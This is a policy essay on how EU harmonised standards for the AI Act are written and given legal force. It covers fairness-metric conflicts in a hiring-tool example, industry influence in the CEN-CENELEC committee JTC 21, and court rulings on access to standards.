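Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, make a stronger claim: no technical standard can certify that an AI system complies with fundamental rights. The AI Act makes this question urgent because it uses methods from product safety law to protect rights such as non-discrimination. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

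1. To certify that a system respects a right, a standard would need a general test that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones.
2. Whether a system violates a right depends on the context, so no general test gives the correct answer everywhere.
3. Deciding how much unfairness to accept in a given case is a value judgement for legislators, regulators and judges. Standards bodies have neither the expertise nor the democratic authority for it.
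4. Following a technical standard therefore cannot establish that a system respects fundamental rights.

The opening premise is correct about certifying results. But Gornet and Maxwell also predict that harmonised standards will always aim to set thresholds because of their legal effects. EN 18286 has since become a harmonised standard without setting a threshold for fairness. It creates a presumption that a provider's quality management meets the law, which is a much smaller claim than saying that the provider's product discriminates against no one.

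To support the premise about context, Gornet and Maxwell point to conflicts between measures of fairness. The best-known case involves COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right because they were using different measures of fairness.

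Even the way errors are summarised can matter. NIST has studied several such measures for face recognition. Suppose one system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% for four ethnic groups, and another has 3% for each. Both average 3%, so a standard that used the average would rate them equal and hide the first system's high error rate for the last group. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal it, but small changes to the test can change that result a lot.

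The premise about authority is the most open to challenge, because safety standards involve value judgements too. Committees routinely set how long a door must resist fire, which implies a view on how much safety is worth paying for. Gornet accepts that safety standards protect a right, the right to life, and that a judge can always find a standard insufficient. She thinks a committee interferes less with a judge's work when it sets a fire limit than when it decides how much discrimination to accept. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because most people want doors to resist fire and argue mainly about cost, while with fairness they also disagree about the goal.

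### The same tool with two fairness scores

A standard can try to avoid settling questions of value by requiring the provider to choose a fairness measure suited to the context, give reasons and report the result, without setting a threshold. Such clauses are realistic, since Gornet notes that a requirement can amount to no more than that companies "shall choose the best metric in their context".

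Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job through the hiring tool. A panel of recruiters judges 75 of the men and 50 of the women to be qualified. The tool invites 60 men, 48 of them qualified, and 40 women, 32 of them qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants invited | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 points |
| Share of qualified applicants invited | 48 of 75 (64%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | None |
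| Share of invited applicants who are qualified | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | None |
| Share of unqualified applicants invited | 12 of 125 (9.6%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 4.3 points |

All these figures describe the same tool on the same day. The vendor can choose the measure in the second row, which researchers call equal opportunity, and truthfully report no gap. A competitor with an identical tool might choose the measure in the first row, demographic parity, and report a gap of ten points, and both vendors would comply. SC 42's technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, covers both kinds of measure without recommending one as best.

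The vendor could not fix this by improving the tool until every row was equal. The rows depend on each other:

share of unqualified people invited = (qualified ÷ unqualified applicants) × (unqualified ÷ qualified people invited) × share of qualified people invited

The result is 75/125 × 12/48 × 64% = 9.6% for men and 50/150 × 8/32 × 64% = 5.3% for women. The last two factors are the same for both sexes, so the results differ only because the panel judged a larger share of the men qualified. As long as that share differs and the tool makes some mistakes, at least one of the last three rows must be unequal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017, using COMPAS as her example.

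A court would also ask how the panel decided who was qualified, which the table doesn't show. If the panel marked people down for career breaks, it wrongly excluded some women from the 50, and the equal figures in the second and third rows hide this discrimination.

The case supports Gornet and Maxwell's conclusion, since a vendor can meet this standard in full and still discriminate unlawfully. It also weakens the idea that committees stay neutral by not choosing a measure of fairness, because the choice then passes to the vendor, which has a financial interest in the answer. Gornet and Maxwell predict that manufacturers will display whichever measure makes them look fair, and that a standard will lend it more credibility. The public may also misread the result. Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU rules, but many people think it guarantees quality, although defective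 breast implants have carried it.

A better version of the standard would require vendors to report all four rows and the counts behind them. It would still set no threshold, but vendors could no longer report only the row that makes them look best, and a regulator could calculate other measures from the counts. The committee would still have to make some value judgements, such as which groups to compare, but these are easier to defend than a limit on discrimination because they determine what information others can see and leave the conclusions to them.

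### The case for writing such standards anyway

Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor and volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that standards for the AI Act should deal with fundamental rights. She thinks standards should give providers methods for working out which rights a system could affect and how to reduce the risk. Courts decide one case at a time, often after the harm, while a developer needs to know what to do beforehand. In her view, standards should not implement rights or balance them against each other, because the law already does that and victims can sue under it.

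Ho-Dac accepts many criticisms of standards bodies, including industry's strong influence and the lack of democratic debate, but she treats these as faults to correct rather than reasons to leave rights out of standards. She also observes that private organisations are often the first to say that standards bodies lack the competence to deal with rights, probably because they want to avoid the subject. If committees left it out, engineers would still make decisions that affect rights, but with less guidance.

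Privacy offers a precedent. The Commission asked for standards to help companies build data protection into their products, and CEN and CENELEC published one, EN 17529, in 2022. It carries no presumption of conformity with EU data protection law. Even so, according to Ho-Dac, some national regulators encourage companies to use privacy standards. The French regulator says that an ISO standard on managing personal data represents the state of the art but does not certify compliance with the law. Such standards give companies practical help while leaving the final decision to judges.

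Gornet and Maxwell want something close to this. They grant that standards can provide a common vocabulary, explain how to carry out an impact assessment, describe the role of an ethics officer and set out the known measures of fairness with their methods. Companies could then compare their products, and authorities would have a uniform way to check them. NIST's face recognition tests show the benefit, since developers compete for good scores on them. Gornet and Maxwell disagree with Ho-Dac mainly over harmonised standards. She thinks these can help protect rights, while they fear that the standards' legal effect will make a description of good practice look like a verdict.

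Documented procedures can also help the judge on whom Gornet and Maxwell's argument relies. A woman who suspects that the hiring tool discriminated against her cannot see the vendor's tests. If the vendor followed IEEE 7003, a court could order it to produce the bias profile, which should record what the vendor knew about the gap and why it accepted it. But someone first has to suspect a problem and bring a case. Under the AI Act, most providers assess their own systems and do not have to publish the results, so these records protect fewer people than they would if providers disclosed them to applicants or employers.

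Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies can resolve questions of bias, but concede that criticising the EU's reliance on them is easier than finding an alternative within the AI Act. They expect that useful guidance would take many documents, because bias means different things in different settings. Gornet likewise proposes that committees concentrate on particular uses of AI. A standard only for hiring tools could specify which groups to compare, how to check the panel's judgements and which figures to give employers. Parliaments and courts would still decide how large a gap between groups the law allows.

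## Who takes part, and does industry dominate?

The contents of a standard for hiring tools would depend on who wrote it, since a vendor, a trade unionist and an equality lawyer would probably disagree about which figures employers should see. Openness, balance and influence are different things, and the common criticism that industry dominates the committees making such choices confuses them.

A committee is open if anyone may join, and balanced if each interest has a fair share of the seats. Influence depends on whose wording ends up in the published text. JTC 21 is fairly open, since anyone in a member country can apply through a national body, but it could fill up with vendors because they can pay someone to attend. Even if trade unions had a quarter of the seats, the committee could reject all their amendments. Most complaints about AI committees are about influence, but most figures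 on them measure balance.

### Three counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as members and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. The resulting list had 143 names.

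| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. Corporations alone make up well under half. The 29 people outside the four groups probably include public officials and staff of standards bodies.

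The list relies mostly on what people say about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to suspect bias, but consultants may be overrepresented because they sell their knowledge of standards and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on JTC 21. Several insiders told the researchers, though, that the list looked accurate.

Gornet and Herman (2024), in *A peek into European standards making for AI*, had better access because they joined the committee. They attended its meetings and interviewed 16 of its experts. Gornet's thesis, which includes the study as a chapter, also analyses the register of the JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects. The register listed 218 names, and the two researchers looked up each person's employer.

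Three in four of the 218 were "private", but this category covers everyone outside government and academia, including consumer groups, trade unions and standards bodies. Transnational companies accounted for almost a third. The register is more reliable than LinkedIn, but it covers only one working group, whose subject may attract more civil society members than others do.

If JTC 21 had only these 218 members, Corporate Europe Observatory's LinkedIn list would be missing 75 of them. The true share of corporations and consultancies could then be anywhere from 36% to 70%, depending on who those 75 were.

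The third count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent out in March 2025, covering nationality, gender and the interests that experts represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that more than half of the committee's experts come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independent.

Two months earlier, the European Commission had given a different impression when it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures at the time, and the membership list that its officials can see gives each expert's national body but not their employer. The Commission may therefore have accepted the numbers that the campaigners had included in their question.

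The word "independents" could explain much of the difference, because a self-employed consultant might well choose that label. If all 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list counted as independent, the business majority would become a non-business majority, with corporations holding 38% of the seats and everyone else 62%.

The LinkedIn list can match the questionnaire's result only if some consultants count as independent. Academics, civil society and all 29 unclassified people add up to 65, or 45%, so at least seven consultants would have to be included to bring the total above half.

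This does not prove that the task group counted consultants as independents. The question cannot be settled from public information, because the results are on a closed platform and the Commission's summary gives neither the response rate nor a definition of "independent". Other possible explanations are that people who worry about industry's role were keener to answer a questionnaire on inclusiveness, or that LinkedIn over-represents business.

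The counts therefore don't settle whether companies and their consultants hold slightly more or slightly less than half the seats. They give much less support to the stronger claim that the largest technology companies have taken over the committee. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives came from European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people or 9% of the list, worked for US companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, and Huawei was the only Chinese company.

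The national committees lean further towards business, and they matter because countries cast the votes. A few national bodies publish their members' names, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted those too. In France, industry had more than half the places on the AI committee, academics and researchers had 18%, and civil society had 4%. In Britain, industry also had more than half, and two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn search because they come from the bodies' own lists, but they cover only three countries.

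### How seats become influence

Membership counts are a poor guide to influence because most members do very little work. One expert told Gornet and Herman that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. Many of the others read the emails and report back to their employers. Each estimate is one person's guess, but if they are even roughly right, most of the 218 people on the register mainly read what others write.

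Time is one reason so few are active. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a British study based on a small number of interviews, the trade union expert Philippe Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month. At that rate, following all 35 documents that JTC 21 had in progress in July 2026 would take between 70 and 350 hours a month, or from about half a full-time job to more than two.

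Participants also have to attend regularly. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC said that some national consumer groups lost their good standing under their national body's rules after missing meetings, and that the committee then disregarded their contributions. Academics have less incentive to take part, because universities reward published papers and standards do not name their authors. One academic told Gornet and Herman about following two online meetings at once on two computers. Companies that employ full-time standards staff do not have these difficulties.

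A large company can also join through several countries. A small German firm sends someone to DIN, while a multinational may join the national body in each country where it has a branch. Its employees then come to JTC 21 as experts from different countries. One expert described seven people from seven countries who raised their hands to make much the same point and turned out to share a line manager. This would look like widespread concern to a chair looking for consensus.

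The story appears in both Corporate Europe Observatory's article and Gornet's thesis, in versions so alike that they probably come from the same anonymous witness. But Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts from different countries defend comments by colleagues from their own company. Two more of Gornet and Herman's interviewees reported similar behaviour.

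One interviewee from a small firm suggested treating each multinational as a country of its own, with a single voice. IEEE SA already does something similar in projects where each organisation has one vote. But the interviewee also said that small firms working in several countries might have to choose one, and that national committees would lose members who know the procedures and get things done.

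Consultants make it harder still to know who wants what. At JTC 21's plenary meetings, participants show their name and country but need not name their employer. Some working groups now ask for the employer, but a consultant can name the consultancy without naming the client. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Nobody has published a list of clients, so it is impossible to tell how common this is.

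Companies can also shape a standard by supplying the text it starts from. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, explained that drafting often begins with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company can submit an internal policy it already has, such as one on testing for bias. If the group builds on that text, the company can comply easily, and anyone who prefers a different approach has to argue for changing it.

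Some posts also bring influence. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the national committee's agreed position. But one expert said that a delegate can still abstain in a way that encourages others to object, or ask a question at the right moment.

The article also criticises Microsoft for hosting a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon for sponsoring one in Turin that November. This is weaker evidence, because the national bodies take turns organising these meetings, and a university hosted the one in Bath that followed Dublin.

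Finally, a company that would prefer no standard can use up the committee's time. One of Gornet and Herman's interviewees said someone could spend three hours on a single paragraph until the other experts gave up and left. Outsiders can't easily tell this tactic from honest care over wording, and people who lose an argument may be quick to suspect bad faith.

### Seats reserved for other interests

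The EU tries to correct the imbalance through the Annex III organisations, named after the annex to its 2012 standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them. The Commission funds one for each of four interests, and all four follow JTC 21. The grants in the table are annual averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Speaks for | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
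|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

SBS has the most important of these posts. It is the convenor, or leader, of the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the discussion and judges when the group agrees. However, SBS represents small businesses, so its role does not give consumers or workers any more say.

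ETUC and SBS proposed the Inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023 and meets monthly. Besides the questionnaire, it has produced a newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the European Ombudsman. The group also used the questionnaire's results to propose ways to make the process more inclusive, but these proposals are on the same closed platform.

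The European Commission says that EU money covers most of the four organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant may pay for the meetings ETUC attends but not for the larger team it would need to keep up with a multinational.

Annex III organisations cannot vote in CEN or CENELEC. They can appeal against a decision, but Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that ANEC appeals less often than it would like because appeals take so much work.

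Other groups find it hard to join. To qualify for Annex III funding, an organisation needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries. None of the civil society groups at the institute's workshop met this condition. A group can instead apply to join as a liaison organisation, which requires representatives in at least four CEN and CENELEC countries. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop groups met that requirement. The institute recommended adding categories to Annex III, such as privacy or education, and funding a central office to help such groups take part.

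Participation has widened somewhat since that study. In 2023 its interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, the auditing group ForHumanity. The Commission has since listed 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants, and says societal groups are clearly better represented than in the work on other safety laws.

But more seats would not help much with questions the committee prefers to avoid. Ansgar Koene, who represents Britain's BSI, told the institute that experts in JTC 21 "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to decide what these mean. James Davenport, also of BSI, gave the example of hiring software. No British or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women or match the pool of applicants, but the software's developers need an answer. He thought lawmakers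 should supply it, so he saw little use in asking civil society groups to interpret the law for the committee.

### Countries and the companies behind them

Almost half of the 218 people on the register that Gornet and Herman studied are listed under France (49), Germany (25), Britain (20) or Italy (13). The register lists people under the country whose national body they joined, which may not be their employer's country. Many employees of American companies, and some of Japanese and Chinese ones, take part through European bodies.

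Some interviewees saw this as a threat to Europe's control over its own rules. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had been the only European in the room at some meetings. Other interviewees thought it normal for companies and countries that the AI Act will affect, including Britain, to have a say.

The European Commission left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it believed that American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. According to CEPS (2023), the United States responded to such moves by pressing the EU for more cooperation on standards. The think tank interface argues that AI standards also matter for foreign policy, and that Europe's foreign policy makers are not involved in setting them.

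Two interviewees told Gornet and Herman that Chinese companies hire consultants, or recruit people from American firms, to strengthen their position. One of the two works for a large technology company and may be describing a competitor, so the claim needs better evidence. The same study found that Chinese companies sometimes work with academics to block American proposals, so industry does not always act as a single bloc.

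Small and large firms also want different things from a standard. An interviewee from a small firm said that small companies usually prefer specific instructions, while large ones have the resources to work out their own way of complying and gain from flexible wording. Large European companies could have sent more people, but according to several interviewees, many don't bother because the benefits are years away and hard to measure.

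### SC 42, IEEE SA and the IETF

Much less is known about who takes part in international committees. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory found for ISO come from a 2004 study that covered all subjects, not just AI. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of participants, academics less than a tenth and NGOs 3%. People who work in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the Observatory that SC 42 is less diverse.

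As of January 2025, the chair of SC 42 was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups.

These posts affect Europe because JTC 21 borrows so much from SC 42. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO and IEC texts. Seven of these texts had a named editor, the person who compiles comments and prepares drafts. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Editors choose the wording that everyone else comments on, though they cannot decide alone what goes into a standard.

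The same people also tend to work at both the European and international levels. One of Gornet and Herman's interviewees estimated that 80% of JTC 21's experts were also in SC 42. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join SC 42, and Dornier said doing so would require twice the resources.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI work at IEEE SA or the IETF. A count should at least be possible for the IETF, since people debate on public mailing lists under their own names. The two editors of the IETF's draft on AI preferences work for Open Future and Mozilla, not for large AI developers, though an editor's employer is only a rough guide to what a group will agree to.

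### The case for industry's role

The Commission defends the number of industry experts by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that most of them work in industry. It adds that private companies are the main users of the standards, so they have a fair claim to help write rules they will have to follow.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. A committee writing tests for hiring tools would probably write tests that do not work if none of its members had built such a tool.

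The argument about expertise is sound, but it applies more to engineers than to the other people companies send. Many of the most active participants specialise in standards procedure. One interviewee from a large technology company, who told Gornet and Herman that industry was the driving force behind standards, also admitted to being "technologically obsolete". Such people are useful because they know how to get a document finished, but their presence does not guarantee that a committee includes anyone with recent experience of training models.

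The argument about compliance also has limits. A vendor that must follow a standard has reason to make it workable, but also to make it cheap to follow. People whom the product could harm do not have to comply with the standard, but a weak one puts them at greater risk. Small firms must comply too, but they are less common on these committees than large ones.

Both arguments justify including industry experts, but not letting a company speak through several countries at once or a consultant hide a client. The committee could require everyone to name their employer and client without losing any expertise. JTC 21's experts have also considered recording their plenary meetings, but the committee rejected the idea by consensus.

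### When a minority changed the text

Two of the best-known examples suggest that industry's dominance of these committees is not complete, but that other participants hardly ever succeed in changing a text. After ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found its suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of ANEC's work on another standard had changed one line.

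However, David Filip, who leads an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even industry's experts are lucky if one to three lines they wrote survive the editing. By that measure, ANEC did no worse than many companies. Cases where industry and its critics wanted different things are a better test of whether industry dominates.

ANEC lost one such dispute, over an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. It brought evidence from burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini thinks they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. This is her account alone, and the dispute didn't involve AI, but it is a clear example of evidence failing to persuade a committee.

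Minorities have done better when they raised something others had not considered. Koene chaired the IEEE group that wrote the bias standard, IEEE 7003. He said that members without a computing background had prompted two annexes in the draft, one on cultural differences in bias and one on how legal systems treat it. Social scientists also led the work of identifying whom a system might affect. In Filip's ISO group, Saint-Aubin helped plan future work and drew attention to decent work as a goal, while others concentrated on innovation. None of this seems to have burdened companies much, which may be why these efforts succeeded.

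Eric Rescorla's objection led the IETF's AI Preferences group to redraw its categories, at least for a while. He did not need allies in several countries to do this.

The most important case in JTC 21 concerned quality management. According to an expert who worked in both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Others said it did not fit the AI Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was the aim. JTC 21 eventually compared the text with the law line by line and wrote EN 18286.

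The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. JTC 21's drafts instead use a definition based on harm to people.

It is hard to know how much credit the critics deserve for these two results, because the Commission agreed with them. Once the Commission had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, a committee that wanted its standard to have legal effect had little choice. The Commission once gave ANEC similar help with a European standard for lifts. The drafters, mainly from five large manufacturers, chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor sight. ANEC could not change the text, but the Commission refused to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

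## How a private standard gains legal force in the EU

The Commission could overrule the lift manufacturers in ANEC's dispute because a harmonised standard has no legal force until the Commission cites it. This arrangement dates from 1985. Before then, European legislators tried to write technical details into the law, one type of product at a time, and governments often took years to agree. Under the "New Approach", laws contain only essential requirements, and standards supply the detail. For example, a law might forbid toys that expose children to harmful chemicals, while a standard explains how a laboratory should test for them.

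The AI Act divides the work in the same way. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate to an appropriate level, and JTC 21 has to turn that into instructions an engineer can follow. Gornet and Maxwell point out that the EU had never before used this method to show compliance with fundamental rights.

### From request to objection

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, governs most of the steps, and Article 40 of the AI Act adds the legal effect. The European Commission explained how it applies these rules to AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

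1. **Request.** The Commission consults the Annex III organisations and then asks CEN and CENELEC for standards. In 2025 it replaced its first AI request with one that matches the final Act. The two bodies must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and societal groups.
2. **Drafting.** Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.
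3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and the request. It often hires outside consultants for such checks, but for AI it relies on its AI Office and its in-house research centre. Under their checklist, tests must be reproducible and the text should not reinterpret the law.
4. **Citation.** If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, but not the text itself.
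5. **Presumption.** From then on, following the standard brings a presumption of conformity.
6. **Objection.** A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard falls short of the law. The Commission then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it.

The Commission has a great deal of power here because it requests the standard, assesses the result and rules on objections to its own decision. A trade union or a rejected job applicant cannot make a formal objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to make one. ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* also calls for a permanent team of reviewers from several disciplines to replace the consultants.

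### What a provider gains by following the standard

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A vendor of hiring software that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the quality management requirements, but still has to show separately that its tool is accurate and that recruiters can oversee it.

Suppose an authority inspects two vendors' quality management. The first shows that it follows EN 18286 clause by clause, so the authority has to prove that the vendor still breaks the law. The second did not follow the standard, so it has to explain its own procedures and convince the authority that they meet every part of Article 17, even if they are just as good. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* describes such alternative proof as often costly.

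Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Standards are optional in law, but firms, especially small ones, may find them hard to avoid using. When the Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she went further and wrote that following them can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

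### The Commission's fallback

The Commission can write the detailed rules itself, as common specifications under Article 41 of the Act, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It must also have no cited standard for the same requirements and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and the Commission has to repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

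Providers have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow a common specification must justify that its solution is at least equivalent to it, whereas a provider that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to meet the Act's requirements.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI, although it was worried about the delays at JTC 21. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

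Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, recommends using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases and asks for clearer safeguards to make their drafting transparent and inclusive. In *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), the two standards bodies say they want other EU laws to have an article on common specifications like the one in the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have an obvious interest in keeping common specifications rare, but the Swedish concern is fair, because officials writing under time pressure would not automatically consult more widely than a committee does.

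### James Elliott Construction: a standard becomes part of EU law

Johansen explains that people long regarded harmonised standards as self-regulation that courts could not review. A dispute over crushed stone in Dublin changed this. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre with stone from Irish Asphalt, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The builder sued, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

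In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could. The standard was part of EU law even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had initiated and monitored the work and the published reference gave the text legal effects.

The Court also held that Irish judges could decide the builder's claim under Irish sales law and did not have to rely on the standard's tests to determine whether the stone was good enough. By the same logic, a vendor of AI hiring tools that follows a harmonised standard could still lose a discrimination case, because the presumption covers only the AI Act's requirements.

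The ruling made the Commission more cautious, since it had to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission says it responded with a new template for requests and new guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. Its list of improvements since the ruling also includes a handbook on standardisation, though the version it cites dates from 2015.

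### Public.Resource.Org: who may read the text for free

If a standard is part of the law, it is hard to justify charging people to read it. In 2018 two non-profit organisations that campaign for free access to the law, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, which according to Verfassungsblog (2024) supported EU laws on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held the copyright and it saw no overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed in 2021.

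On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects" (Court press release, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, 2024). The Court had already held in *James Elliott Construction* that it could interpret such standards, and the new judgment gave the public a way to obtain them.

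But the judgment did not abolish copyright in standards. The two organisations had relied on the EU's access-to-documents law, which lets people request documents from EU institutions. IBF Solutions, which writes about product compliance, describes two readings of the judgment. Under the first, copyright can still restrict what people do with a standard after they receive it. Under the second, held by the organisations' lawyers, the Commission must give free access to every harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal.

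The Commission has since moved towards broad access. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of its standards policy unit summarised the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible", according to the EU's economic and social advisory committee (EESC, 2026). CEN and CENELEC accept what they call free readability but want to keep their copyright. Anyone could then read a standard on a screen without paying, but a company might still need a licence to copy it into its own manuals.

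By the Court's reasoning, people should be able to obtain EN 18286 through the Commission now that it has cited the standard, but DIN charges for the German edition. The price is small for a company, although it may need several standards to cover the whole Act. The price is a more serious obstacle for a job applicant who wants to know what the vendor should have done.

The standards bodies do have a financial problem, though. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the judgment could curb their lucrative sales of standards. Those sales help to pay for the staff who organise committees and ballots. If a national body made up the lost income by charging more for committee seats, small firms and charities would find it harder to help write standards, even though the public could read them more easily. Public funding would avoid this at the taxpayer's expense.

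### ISO and IEC go to court

On 27 September 2024 the Commission granted requests for access to international standards belonging to ISO and IEC. In December the two bodies sued in the General Court to annul that decision. They argued that the Commission should have consulted them first. According to the notice of the action, *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they also argued that it had failed to assess whether an overriding public interest applied to international standards, "as opposed to Harmonised Standards". Their last ground was that the Commission had not considered how disclosure would affect international relations.

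The distinction matters because European committees adopt many international standards. The Commission can argue that a standard has the same legal effect in the EU whoever wrote it, so the people who must follow it have the same need to read it. ISO and IEC can argue that they write and sell their standards for use worldwide, so they could lose customers elsewhere if access in the EU were free.

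EN 18286 falls outside this dispute because JTC 21 wrote it. The dispute would matter more if the Commission cited the planned standard on AI system logs, which comes from ISO and IEC. An argument that protected only international texts would also have the odd result that, as JTC 21 borrowed more from ISO, Europeans could read less of the AI Act's detail without paying.

### The case against closed committees

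The 2024 judgment concerned finished standards, but Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same principles should apply to their drafting. It reasons that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court found, and that EU law must be made openly so that people can see who shaped it and hold them to account. JTC 21's working papers and its members' affiliations are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the way the EU makes these standards falls short of the rule of law.

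CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in their work, and the minutes of meetings are not public either. Experts transfer to CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, though they may keep using their own material if this does not harm the joint text. Under a code of conduct, someone who learns something in a meeting that is not in the official minutes may use it, but may not identify the speaker or the speaker's employer without consent.

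CEN and CENELEC point out that they have published more than usual about this committee, JTC 21. Besides the newsletter and the public enquiry, it has a website and a LinkedIn group. These show what the committee is working on, but not who proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative.

The Commission mainly replies that a draft has no legal effect. Until a standard is cited in the Official Journal, following it brings no presumption of conformity, so the text is not yet part of EU law. The Commission says that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law either, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not apply to them. It adds that it must refuse to disclose such material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

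This reading is plausible because the judgment was about finished texts, but it doesn't answer the argument about openness. A bill has no legal effect until it is adopted, yet people expect to see who proposed it and how it changed. By the time a standard is cited, the committee has already made the choices in it. In the Commission's view, even citation gives the public access only to the text, not to the record of how the committee wrote it.

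The commercial argument is also stronger for some documents than for others. Free copies of a late draft could reduce sales because the draft is close to the standard that DIN and BSI sell, but disclosing who employs the experts would not. In January 2025 the Commission also gave data protection as a reason for keeping the minutes closed, but JTC 21 could publish its members' employers without their names.

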